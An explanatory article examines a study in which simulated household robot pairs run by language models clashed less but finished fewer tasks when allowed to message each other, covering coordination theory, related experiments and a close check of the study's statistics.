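# Why letting cooperating language-model agents talk can lower their task success

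## What is a dialogue channel between agents, and why was it expected to help?

A dialogue channel lets AI agents that share a task send each other free-form text messages while they work. The agents here are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which a program has connected to actions such as steering a simulated robot or editing a file. Dialogue was expected to help because each agent can report what it has found and what it is about to do, so a pair should collide less and complete more tasks. That expectation has held up only in part. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), pairs of simulated household robots that could talk clashed far less often than pairs that could not, but they also completed fewer tasks.

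### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. A program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The household robots use a common version of this loop, called ReAct. At each turn, the program assembles a prompt with four parts: the task instruction, a text description of what the agent has found in the house so far, a list of the actions it can take, and a record of its earlier reasoning and actions. The model writes a short passage of reasoning and then names one action, such as going to the kitchen or picking up a cup. Software extracts the action and passes it to a motor routine, which carries it out in the simulator. The result comes back as a line of text, called an observation, which the program adds to the record before the loop starts again. The loop ends when the task is done or the agents reach the step limit, which was 10,000 per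 task in the household study.

The model has only that prompt to work from. A partner's message is added to it as a few more lines of text among many, and helps only if the model uses it when writing its next action.

### A shared goal without a shared view

Suppose two robots have to fill the kettle and put it on the dining table. PARTNR, the collection of household tasks that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used, pairs a four-legged robot with a humanoid one. Each keeps its own map of the house, which branches from rooms to furniture to objects. The map leaves out rooms the robot has not visited and anything inside unopened cupboards. The robots start in different rooms, and neither can read the other's map. Each therefore sees only part of the situation, a condition called partial observability.

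The robots also differ in what they can do. Only the humanoid can fill, pour, clean, or switch appliances on and off. Say the four-legged robot starts in the kitchen and finds the kettle in a cupboard. It cannot fill it. The humanoid could, but it is in the bedroom and has no kettle on its map. (The humanoid could in principle do the whole job alone, since its list of actions includes everything the other robot can do. It would have to search the house first, and searching uses up steps.)

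A silent team, meaning agents that share a task but have no dialogue channel, can still coordinate here. The four-legged robot can carry the kettle to a place where the humanoid will find it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, call this indirect communication. One agent's action changes what the other observes, and that observation serves as a message.

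Agents that can talk have a more direct way to share what they know and what they plan to do. In the household study, the channel is a message store shared by both robots. One robot sends a line of text, the program stamps it with the sender and the time, and the line appears in the partner's prompt the next time it plans. If the humanoid received the message "The kettle is on the kitchen counter and I can't fill it", it would not have to search for the kettle. "I'll bring the kettle, you clear the table" would keep the two robots from reaching for the same object.

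### The formal case for talking

The intuition has a mathematical counterpart, which starts from the Markov decision process, a model of a single decision-maker. At each step, the agent sees which state the world is in and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. In the partially observable version, the agent gets only a clue to the state at each step, so it must base its choice on all the clues so far.

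A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, puts several agents into such a world. Each agent gets its own clues and picks its own actions, but what happens next depends on all their actions, and they share one reward. In the kettle example, the state is the position of every object and whether the kettle is full, the clues are what each robot sees from where it stands, and the team is rewarded when a full kettle is on the table. A plan for the team gives each agent a rulebook that lists what to do after every sequence of clues it might have received. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward.

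The number of possible rulebooks grows quickly. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2^10, or 1,024, observation histories. If the agent can choose between two actions for each history, there are 2^1,024 possible rulebooks, a number with 309 digits. A lone agent can simplify the problem by reducing its history to a belief, which is a probability for each state of the world, and planning from that. For a team, a belief about the house is not enough, because the humanoid's best move depends on what the other robot will do. That depends on what the other robot has seen, which the humanoid does not know.

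*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) shows how much harder this makes the problem. The question is whether any plan can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. For one agent with partial observability, earlier work had placed this question among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. They judged that the worst cases will "most likely" take doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential, but did not prove this.

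Their proof also shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a game in which two agents each learn one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile to put there. They lose if the tiles break the matching rules, for instance if the two positions are neighbours and the tiles do not fit side by side. Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of winning only if they have agreed beforehand on a consistent tiling of the whole grid. If they could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit.

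Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which dates from 2002, turned that observation into theorems. One of them covers the case where sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and every agent reports its full observation at every step. If the team acts as well as it can on the pooled information, it does at least as well as it would under any other arrangement, including silence or lying. This is because an agent that knows everything its partners have seen can work out what it would have known under the other arrangement, and then act exactly as it would have acted.

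The team can therefore plan as if it were one agent with several bodies, which lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP to PSPACE. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür credit this step to Goldman and Zilberstein, but Pynadath and Tambe proved it. Goldman and Zilberstein treat an easier case, in which the agents' combined views show the whole state. In that case, free messages lower the complexity to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Pynadath and Tambe's results for the different cases fit in a small table, where each entry names the class in which the planning problem is among the hardest.

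| Messages | Each agent sees everything | Together the agents see everything | Even together they miss something |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Possible, at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE |

In the first column, where every agent already sees everything, talk makes no difference. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a small experiment, with six runs per set-up and free, reliable messages. Agents that could watch each other did about as well without communication as with it, because they could infer a partner's task from its movements. Communication mattered more when agents could not watch each other, especially when the list of tasks was long.

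### What the theorems assume

In theory, then, a team that can talk cannot do worse than a silent one if sending messages carries no penalty. If a real team does worse, at least one condition of the theorem must have failed.

The theorem requires each agent to report exactly what it observed, in full, at every step. A language model instead sends text it generates, which may leave out the kettle or mention one that neither robot has seen.

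Messages also have to take little time or effort. Once sending one carries a penalty, the middle row of the table applies and the worst case is as hard as with no channel at all, since the penalty can be too large for a message to be worth sending. Bernstein and colleagues open with two box-pushing robots that lose pushing time whenever they communicate. Pynadath and Tambe examined STEAM, a teamwork program of the 1990s that sends a message when the chance of a mix-up, multiplied by the penalty for the mix-up, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. Even with that rule, STEAM tended to communicate too much in a wide range of settings. Some current work on language-model agents also builds in a penalty. In the set-up of *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a message takes time that the agent could have spent acting, and it arrives one step late.

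Then the partner has to understand the message and use it. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without error, that agents forget nothing, and that all agents share the same model of the world and know that they do. Whether each assumption holds for language models is an open question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides the problem into three questions: whether the format of the messages can carry the information the team needs, whether the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and whether the receiver uses it correctly. Communication about the kettle can fail at any of these points. A channel that allows only "yes" and "no" cannot easily convey where it is, a talkative robot may describe the sofa instead, and a humanoid that has read the right message may still search the bedroom.

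A less visible assumption is that the team plans together before it starts. Goldman and Zilberstein state explicitly that their agents can share everything while the plan is being made and are on their own only when they carry it out. This lets them prove that reporting observations is as good as any richer language when the agents' views together show the whole state and every message carries the same penalty. Commitments and instructions add nothing if the rulebooks already settle who does what. The household robots have no such rulebooks. Each has its own planner, and the two first interact during the task.

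Agents like these can pool everything they know and still not know who should do what. If two cups need fetching and either robot could take either one, two assignments are equally good, and a robot can't work out from a full map of the house which cup to fetch. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that treating a team as a single planner preserves the value of the best plan but loses the information about which of several best plans each agent will follow. Talk between agents that plan separately therefore has to both pass on facts and settle who does what. A channel could stop the robots from grabbing the same cup and still be bad at passing on facts.

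### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Beyond the theorems, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named communication as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, alongside understanding, commitment and institutions. Early language-model systems then seemed to confirm that communication helps. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür list two of the best known, CoELA and RoCo, among systems that let agents communicate and report better task success. Neither is good evidence that agents do better when they can talk, because the reported gains don't come from comparing agents with and without communication.

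In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) tested CoELA, an agent built on GPT-4, on household chores. Their main results compare a team with one agent. A conventional planning program working alone needed 111 steps on average, and two CoELA agents needed 57. But two copies of the conventional program needed only 75, so most of the saving came from adding a second agent. Switching off messages between the AI agents caused no significant drop in performance. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of communicating efficiently when every message takes time. Talking did help when the partner was a person. The eight participants worked less efficiently with a silent CoELA and trusted it less, rating it 4.7 out of 7 against 6.3 for the talking version.

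*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) had robot arms discuss each step before acting, and compared them with a single GPT-4 planner that saw everything and directed all the arms. According to the theory, a team with perfect communication could do as well as that planner. The arms that talked beat the planner on two of six tasks, including sorting cubes, where they succeeded 93% of the time against its 70%. They did worse on the other four, most clearly at packing groceries, with 44% against 82%. These figures measure how close discussion comes to pooled information, but they do not show whether discussion helped the arms, because *RoCo* did not test a team that could not talk.

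Other studies compare different ways of talking. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, found that teams of three household agents with no assigned structure sent redundant messages and interrupted each other's work. Naming a leader made GPT-3.5 teams about 10% faster. GPT-4 teams with a leader were about 5% faster, but that difference could be due to chance. All these teams could talk, so the result is about how to organise a channel once a team has one.

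The relevant comparison is between a team that can talk and a team that can't. Both have the same models, tasks, starting positions and step budget, so only the channel differs. An early test of this kind switched off CoELA's messages on only ten household tasks. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür centred their study on this comparison.

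## What happened when simulated household robots were allowed to talk?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found that robots allowed to talk clashed less but also finished fewer tasks, with all three language models they tried. They released their paper in May 2026, revised it in July, and presented a poster with the same results in August at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research.

### The set-up

The tasks come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), Meta's collection of 100,000 household chores in 60 simulated houses. Some chores, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, have steps that either robot can do in any order. Others require a particular arrangement (books next to each other on a shelf), a particular order (candles off the dining table before the plates go on), or an action only the humanoid can perform (washing dishes).

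An episode is one attempt at one task in one house. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür ran the same 100 episodes with a silent team and with a talking team. Both teams had the same two robots, starting rooms and limit of 10,000 simulator steps. That limit is generous, since the silent pairs in Chang and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model, needed about 3,300 steps on average.

When a robot decides to pick up a cup, the simulator carries out the movement using information that no real robot would have, so the motor skill does not fail. Chang and colleagues had found that when silent pairs instead used movement skills learned by a neural network, success fell from 73% to 57%, because the robots often failed to recover after a fumbled pick-up or an incomplete search. With perfect skills, a failed task points to a problem in the robots' decisions.

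In the talking team, a robot could use its turn to send a message instead of taking a physical action, an arrangement Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call "Synchronous-Costed". Reading a message did not use up a turn. A robot planned again whenever it received a message, finished an action or noticed a change in the house. The robots' instructions were to write only when necessary, and pairs running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent fewer than four messages per episode on average.

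The study mainly used Anthropic's Sonnet. It also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. All three models date from 2024.

### How the study scores an episode

Each PARTNR task comes with a small scoring program that divides the task into parts, 4.7 on average. Each part is a statement about the house, such as "the book is on the desk". The program also contains rules about the parts, for instance that one must come true before another.

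A part counts as complete if it was true at some point in the episode and the team followed every rule that applies to it. Some parts need to be true only for a while, such as when two toys must sit side by side before the robots move them elsewhere. Others have a rule that they must still be true at the end.

For a single episode, the scores are:

- percent complete = parts completed / parts in the task
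- success = 1 if percent complete is 1, and 0 otherwise
- conflict rate = joint decision points with identical choices / all joint decision points

The success rate is the average of the second score over many episodes, or the share in which the team completed everything. A joint decision point is a simulator step at which both robots plan their next move. Their choices are identical if both robots choose the same action and target, so the score rises if both decide to explore the kitchen or to pick up the same cup.

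Suppose the instruction is "Put the book and the pen on the desk, then fill the vase and put it on the desk." This task has four parts: the book is on the desk, the pen is on the desk, the vase is full, and the vase is on the desk. The first two must be done before the others. The robots move the book and the pen, the humanoid fills the vase in the kitchen, then both robots stop. They have completed three of the four parts in the right order, so percent complete is 0.75. Success is 0, the same as for a team that did nothing.

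Suppose the two robots planned at the same moment five times during this episode. The first time, both chose to explore the study, and later both chose to pick up the book. They chose different actions the other three times, so the conflict rate is 2/5, or 0.40. In one of those three cases, the humanoid decided to pick up the pen while the other robot decided to walk over to it. That was probably wasteful too, but it doesn't count as a conflict because the actions differ.

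### Less conflict, fewer finished tasks

With Sonnet, letting the robots talk cut the conflict rate from 94.1% to 1.5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 70.6% to 52.9%. The table gives the rates for Sonnet and the percentage-point changes for all three models.

| Measure | Sonnet, silent | Sonnet, talking | Change, Sonnet | Change, Haiku | Change, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
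| Success rate | 70.6% | 52.9% | −17.7 | −36.8 | −5.0 |
| Percent complete | 75.5% | 71.6% | −3.9 | −33.1 | −1.2 |
| Conflict rate | 94.1% | 1.5% | −92.6 | −60.2 | −40.5 |

The comparison covers the 80 episodes that ran to completion in every set-up. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report p-values below 0.01 for the fall in success with each model, using a paired Wilcoxon test, which compares the two versions of each episode. There are reasons to be wary of the exact figures, but success fell with all three models. Letting the robots send messages for free did not restore it.

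The silent robots finished about seven tasks in ten, even though they made the same, conflicting choice at 94% of joint decision points. If two robots head for the same cup, one of them wastes its time, but the cup still gets moved. With 10,000 steps available, a team can waste a lot of time and still finish. Duplication may also provide a backup, because a part that both robots pursue gets done if either succeeds. When the robots split the work, each part depends on one robot doing what it said it would do.

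The drop in conflict is also a poor guide to the loss in success. Conflict fell most in Sonnet teams, but Haiku teams lost about twice as much success.

Sonnet teams lost almost 18 points of success when they talked but only 4 points of percent complete, so many of the talking teams that failed must have done a good part of the work. Because every successful episode has a percent complete of 1, the silent teams' successes account for 70.6 of their 75.5 points. That leaves 4.9 points for the 29.4% of episodes that failed, so the silent teams that failed had completed only about 17% of their task on average. The same calculation gives about 40% for the talking teams that failed.

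If the channel changed percent complete only in the 17.7% of episodes where talking turned a success into a failure, those episodes would account for the whole 3.9-point loss. Their teams would have fallen short by about 22% of the task, or roughly one of the 4.7 parts in a typical task. On this reading, the typical loss looks like the vase in the invented episode, where the team does most of the job and then stops or gets stuck.

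Mistral Large fits the same pattern, with about 24% of the task left undone for each success lost. For Haiku, however, the figure is 90%, so Haiku teams that failed because of the channel seem to have got almost nothing done. Conflict and success both fell in each case, but these look like two different kinds of failure, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

The estimate holds only if talking made no difference elsewhere. If talking helped some teams that would otherwise have failed, the teams it hurt must have lost more than estimated. It did help in at least one case.

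### An episode in which talking worked

The instruction in episode 771 was to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food, then move both to the kitchen shelves. The silent Sonnet team completed a third of the task, and the talking team completed all of it. The silent team's score would fit a task with three parts (the toys are together, the pineapple is on the shelves, the food is on the shelves) of which it managed one.

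The four-legged robot sent the first message, at step 2,403. It divided the job into two phases and offered to put the pineapple on the kitchen counter, where the food could then go next to it. It asked the humanoid to wait for an update before starting on the shelves. The humanoid agreed nine steps later. At step 2,724, the four-legged robot reported that the pineapple was in place and sent the exact command for putting the food next to it. Three steps later, it said that the first phase was complete and that the humanoid could start the second.

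The episode ended after 6,869 steps. (This fits the limit of 10,000 in the paper. The poster gives the limit as 2,000, which can't have applied here.)

Messages could help with this task because order matters. A robot that takes the pineapple straight to the shelves can spoil its partner's work, and Chang and colleagues found that success was 27% lower on tasks with a required order than on tasks without constraints. The robot and the humanoid used messages to settle who would do what and when. The robot also told the humanoid where the toy pineapple was before the humanoid had seen it.

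Dongre and Hakkani-Tür picked this episode as an illustration, so it shows that talking can rescue a task but not how often it does. Sonnet's success rate fell overall, so more episodes must have gone from success to failure than from failure to success.

### How much could talking have helped?

Even perfect communication might not have raised success by much. Chang and colleagues compared silent pairs of robots with a single planner that controlled both robots and had complete information about both, so it needed no messages. In both set-ups, the planners ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and did not know at the start where the objects were.

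| Set-up | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 73% | 2,519 |
| Silent pair | 73% | 3,295 |
| One planner controlling both | 74% | 2,298 |

The silent pairs were slower than a single agent because they repeated each other's work or did things the task did not require. Central control removed that waste and cut the number of steps by 30%, but it raised success by only one percentage point. Human pairs also finished faster than one person (2,370 steps against 3,047), but the success rate was 93% in both cases.

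This makes sense because the language models in Chang and colleagues' experiments skipped steps, did them in the wrong order, undid finished work, or put objects on the wrong furniture. A robot that makes such mistakes will probably still make them after its partner has told it where the kettle is. That could explain why dialogue would fail to help, but not why it lowered success in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's study. An unusually strong silent team does not explain the drop, since Sonnet's silent success rate of 71% is close to the 73% that Chang and colleagues measured.

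Current models are much more capable than the three in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with them. In *LLawCo*, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) also added communication between agents to PARTNR. They trained agents to follow rules drawn from past failures, such as "Talk when necessary", and raised success by an average of 4.5% across four models. That gain is relative to another system whose agents could talk, so it does not show whether a silent team would have done better.

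The closest test with newer models did not use messages. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 PARTNR tasks with four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. In some runs, whenever the two agents were in the same room, the software updated both of their maps with the true position and state of every object that either one knew about. This is close to an ideal report of the facts because it is complete, accurate and instant, and takes no effort from either agent. It reduced the number of steps by up to 25%, with little change in task success.

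Even accurate information could do harm, though. The weakest model did worst when agents shared what they knew about objects but could not see what their partner was doing. The shared facts did not include their source, so an agent might learn that a cup had moved without knowing that its partner had moved it. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that delay, effort and errors in the messages cannot explain this result, because there were none. The problem must lie in how the model used the information.

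In another test, agents that exchanged no messages were asked to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. They mentioned their partner much more often in their reasoning, but success fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The prompts also described the partner's possible actions, which may have contributed to the effect.

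## How firm are these numbers, and what does the conflict score count?

The fall in success looks real for Sonnet and Haiku, but for Mistral Large it is too small to distinguish from chance. Conflict fell a lot with all three models. That fall probably overstates how much better the talking robots divided the work, because the conflict score can also drop for other reasons.

### What the conflict score counts

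The score counts only identical choices, so it misses some clashes, like the one over the pen in the invented episode. It can also count harmless matches. Both robots can choose "Wait" or "Done", which take no target, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's formula makes no exception for them. If both robots correctly declare the task finished at the same moment, the formula would count that as a conflict.

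Two copies of one model also tend to choose alike. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Qwen model had to collect eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent selected it. Pairs that used ReAct, the same loop the household robots used, collected all eight targets in 41% of episodes, and 49% of their steps achieved nothing. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower was not enough to make them choose differently. With randomness in the model's output turned off, no pair finished an episode, with or without these names. Both agents went for the same obvious target, collided, and then changed their minds in the same way.

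Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents drawing their choices from the same probabilities over K targets collide at least 1/K of the time. Such a pair can therefore collect eight targets in the minimum of four steps at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 of the time, or about 27%. But the silent Sonnet pairs matched at 94% of joint decision points, even though they started in different rooms. That is far more often than if they had chosen randomly among several options.

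Anything that makes the robots' turns differ lowers the conflict rate. Under paid messaging, sending a message does this automatically because it uses up the sender's turn. Suppose a silent pair makes 20 joint decisions and matches on 19 of them, for a conflict rate of 95%. If one robot instead sends a message at four of those points while its partner acts, those four decisions can't match. (An average Sonnet episode has about four messages.) If the pair still matches on 15 of the other 16, the conflict rate is 15/20, or 75%. It has fallen by 20 points even though the robots are still going for the same cups.

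This effect alone could bring the rate down to Sonnet's 1.5% only if joint decisions were rare. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report how many there were. They may well have been rare in silent episodes, because after the first step the robots finish their actions at different times and so seldom plan at the same moment.

Results with free messaging are easier to interpret, because a message there accompanies an action and doesn't use up a turn. Sonnet's conflict rate was 22.4% with free messaging and 1.4% when the instructions also encouraged messages, so most of the fall must have a cause other than messages using up turns. An agreed division of labour is the obvious candidate, but a message also makes the two robots' prompts different, and two copies of the model with different prompts may choose different actions without having agreed on anything.

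### Duplicated work as insurance

Matching choices may even have helped the silent teams. If a task has five parts and each robot completes any given part nine times in ten, a pair that splits the parts completes all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If both robots attempt every part and their failures are independent, each part gets done with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the pair completes the task 95% of the time. Matching choices would then raise both the conflict score and the success rate.

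Roboticists sometimes duplicate work on purpose. *Redundant Robot Assignment on Graphs with Uncertain Edge Costs* (2018) proposes sending several robots to the same goal when travel times are uncertain. *Fair Robust Assignment using Redundancy* (2021) develops the idea for rescue and emergency delivery, where speed can justify the extra robots. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) suggests redundancy as a remedy for language-model agents that abandon tasks or make things up, but leaves testing this to future work.

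Insurance, where one robot makes up for the other's failure, is a plausible explanation for the household robots' results, but Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did not test it. Its weak point is the assumption that the robots fail independently. If both misread the instruction and put the kettle on the wrong table, having a second robot doesn't help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about voting among copies, which can make them agree without making them correct.

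Using different models does not guarantee a gain either. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models read the same pages about chemical hazards, and a majority vote decided which hazard codes to keep. The best of the three, GPT-5-mini, never failed on its own, and the sample was too small to show whether the vote performed differently from GPT-5-mini alone.

PARTNR's own figures are also evidence against a large insurance effect, because its silent pairs succeeded no more often than one agent alone. But a second agent can also undo finished work, which could cancel out the benefit of having a backup. A fairer test would give silent pairs a fixed split of the work. If their success dropped too, the loss of overlap would be a more likely explanation than talking for the lower success of pairs that talk.

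### Do the success rates add up?

A success rate over N episodes must be a whole number divided by N. For the Sonnet comparison, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give N as 100 in their text but as 80 in their table caption. The table's five rates are 0.706, 0.529, 0.471, 0.412 and 0.392. None is a multiple of 1/100, and at most one could be a rounded multiple of 1/80. The silent rate of 0.706, for example, would require about 56.5 successes in 80 episodes.

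All five success rates fit 51 episodes, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes, and no other episode count up to 100 fits them all. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only about one in twenty three-decimal figures is a rounded multiple of 1/51. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't mention 51 episodes. Haiku's fall of 0.368 doesn't fit 51 or 80 episodes, though 28 out of 76 would match.

Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so only the episodes whose outcome changed show whether talking helped or hurt. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each change were equally likely to go either way. Mistral Large's success rate fell by 0.050, a net loss of four successes in 80 episodes. The p-value is lowest if four episodes went from success to failure and none went the other way, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125. If five got worse and one got better,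 p rises to 0.22.

Yet Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report p-values below 0.01 for every model, and their poster repeats the claim. A p-value that low requires at least eight changes, all in the same direction. Their use of the Wilcoxon test doesn't explain the gap. The test gives larger changes more weight, but every change here is the same size, so its exact version gives the same result as the sign test. A common approximation gives a lower p-value, but it is still 0.046.

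The table compares the best case for each comparison with the reported value. It assumes 51 episodes for Sonnet and 80 for Mistral Large.

| Comparison | Net successes lost | Smallest possible exact p | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, paid messaging against silence | 9 | 0.004 | below 0.01 |
| Sonnet, free against paid messaging | 6 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| Sonnet, paid messaging with and without encouragement | 3 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
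| Mistral Large, paid messaging against silence | 4 | 0.125 | below 0.01 |

Sonnet's loss against silence holds up fairly well. The best case, in which no episode improved with talking, can't quite apply if the 51 episodes include the one with the toy pineapple, where only the talking team succeeded. There must then have been at least ten losses alongside that gain, which gives an exact p of 0.012 at best. The approximation gives 0.007, so the reported value is believable if few other episodes improved. Haiku's fall is so large that, with 76 or 80 episodes, p would be below 0.01 whatever the mix of gains and losses.

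This analysis treats each episode as one observation. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür do not say whether they ran each episode several times or tested something other than single successes, either of which could produce smaller p-values. As it stands, the Mistral Large result is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a small gain.

### Dropped episodes, older models and no one-agent baseline

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür ran 100 episodes with Sonnet and dropped 20 that didn't end properly with at least one version of the channel. Running out of steps apparently counted as a proper end, so something else went wrong in those 20. They dropped the same episodes from the silent results, which keeps the tasks identical, but the selection still depends on what happened when the robots could talk.

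Including the 20 missing episodes probably wouldn't show a benefit from talking. To reverse the result, the talking team would have had to succeed on at least 15 more of those episodes than the silent team. If the talking team had failed all 20 and the silent team had succeeded at its usual rate, the loss over 100 episodes would be about 28 points instead of 18.

The age of the models is a bigger worry. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer and older models in one-round games without messages, telling each model that its counterpart was a copy of itself. They scored outcomes from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0 for a game-theoretic benchmark. In games that reward choosing differently, three of Google's small Gemma models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. If two current models already divide the work without messages,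 letting them talk would remove less conflict and less duplication.

The study also didn't test one robot working alone. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that neither robot can solve the tasks alone, but the humanoid can perform every action its partner can. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a lone agent completed 68% of the tasks that involve changing an object's state, such as cleaning or filling it, and the silent pair completed 66%. On a separate set of test tasks, the lone agent completed 68% overall and the silent pair 63%.

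A Sonnet humanoid working alone might therefore have beaten the talking pair's 53%, in which case the team would have done better with the other robot switched off. If it had managed only about 50% alone, the second robot would have to account for the silent pair's increase to 71%, which would fit the insurance explanation.

### Other ways to measure conflict

Chang and colleagues measure wasted work more directly, as the share of successful actions that did not advance the task. In successful episodes, this "extraneous effort" was 21% for silent pairs, 5% for a lone agent and 4% for a single planner controlling both robots. Pairs of people wasted more effort than one person (15% against 9%) but still finished sooner, so even this measure does not reliably indicate performance.

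*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with a single agent and counts the teams' extra computation as overhead. It separately records how similar the agents' outputs are, and treats that similarity as relevant to correcting errors. The household score counts similarity only as a fault, but some tasks require it. In another version of Yuan and colleagues' test, a target counts only if both agents select it at the same step, and ReAct pairs succeeded in 97% of those episodes.

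Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, keep clashes and output apart using a classic puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five grab the fork on their left, nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock. These results are for agents that act at the same time and cannot send messages:

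| Agent | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random choice | 13% | 0.303 |

GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok served almost the same number of meals despite very different deadlock rates. Random choice had the fewest deadlocks but served about a third fewer meals than those three models. The deadlock rates are rough because each row covers only 20 to 30 episodes, and GPT-5.2's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

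In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) separate the quantities further. They had teams of two to six agents choose destinations on a grid they could all see in full. The agents ranked the destinations and exchanged their rankings once. When several wanted the same place, each independently named the agent that should get it. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided. Seven models played 500 trials each and produced 8,511 conflicts.

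Agents running on five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. With every model, teams finished sooner on average than when a fixed rule gave the place to the lowest-numbered agent. So agents with a full view can settle most conflicts without negotiating, although the study did not compare them with agents that could negotiate.

However, teams that agreed more often did not always finish in fewer steps. Qwen2.5-VL teams agreed in 95.9% of conflicts, but they had 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as teams using either Gemma 4 model. They took 15.4 steps on average, compared with 13.7 and 13.8 for the Gemma teams. Teams using Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed in only 90.2% of conflicts but finished about a step sooner than the Qwen2.5-VL teams.

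## Does the cost of talking explain the loss?

The simplest explanation for the lower success is that talking takes turns or attention away from the task. A robot that spends a turn writing a message can't use that turn to carry a cup, and a robot that has to read a message may lose track of what it was doing. For Sonnet, lost turns can't be the main cause, because success stayed low when messages no longer took up turns. Distraction and interruption are harder to rule out.

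### How paid and free messaging work

When sending a message takes up a turn, a robot has to choose between messaging and a physical action, such as moving or picking something up. If the humanoid sends a message, it can't go for the cup until it next plans.

Under free messaging, the model fills in a form with a thought, an optional message and a required action, so the humanoid can announce that it is fetching the cup and set off in the same turn.

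If lost turns cause the whole loss, letting the robots send messages without using a turn should bring success back to about the silent team's 71%, however much they talk. If messages distract the robots or interrupt their work, success should stay low or fall further, because the robots will probably send more messages when doing so doesn't use a turn. False or useless messages would have the same effect, so the test can rule out lost turns as the whole cause but can't distinguish between the other explanations.

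Lost turns were an unlikely culprit to begin with. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür charge one step for a message, and Sonnet pairs sent about four messages per episode. Even if the limit was 2,000 steps, as the current version of the paper states, messages took up only about 0.2% of it. In the episode with the toy pineapple, the four-legged robot sent one message at step 2,724 and another at step 2,727, so the first one delayed it by three steps at most. (The main text of the paper says that reading a message is free, while a table caption says that it costs a turn too. Even twice the price would be tiny.)

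### Success when messages cost nothing

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared five set-ups with Sonnet. In two of them, the instructions encouraged the robots to send messages often, instead of only when necessary. The last column of the table comes from the success rate and percent complete, using the same calculation as before for teams that failed.

| Set-up | Messages per episode | Success rate | Percent complete | Percent complete in failed episodes |
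|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 70.6% | 75.5% | 17% |
| Paid | 3.76 | 52.9% | 71.6% | 40% |
| Paid, encouraged | 4.18 | 47.1% | 61.5% | 27% |
| Free | 13.35 | 41.2% | 52.0% | 18% |
| Free, encouraged | 19.15 | 39.2% | 41.0% | 3% |

Agents sent more than three times as many messages when messages were free, but this restored none of the lost success. If each success rate comes from 51 episodes, as appears to be the case, the silent pairs completed 36 tasks and the pairs with free messaging completed 21, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

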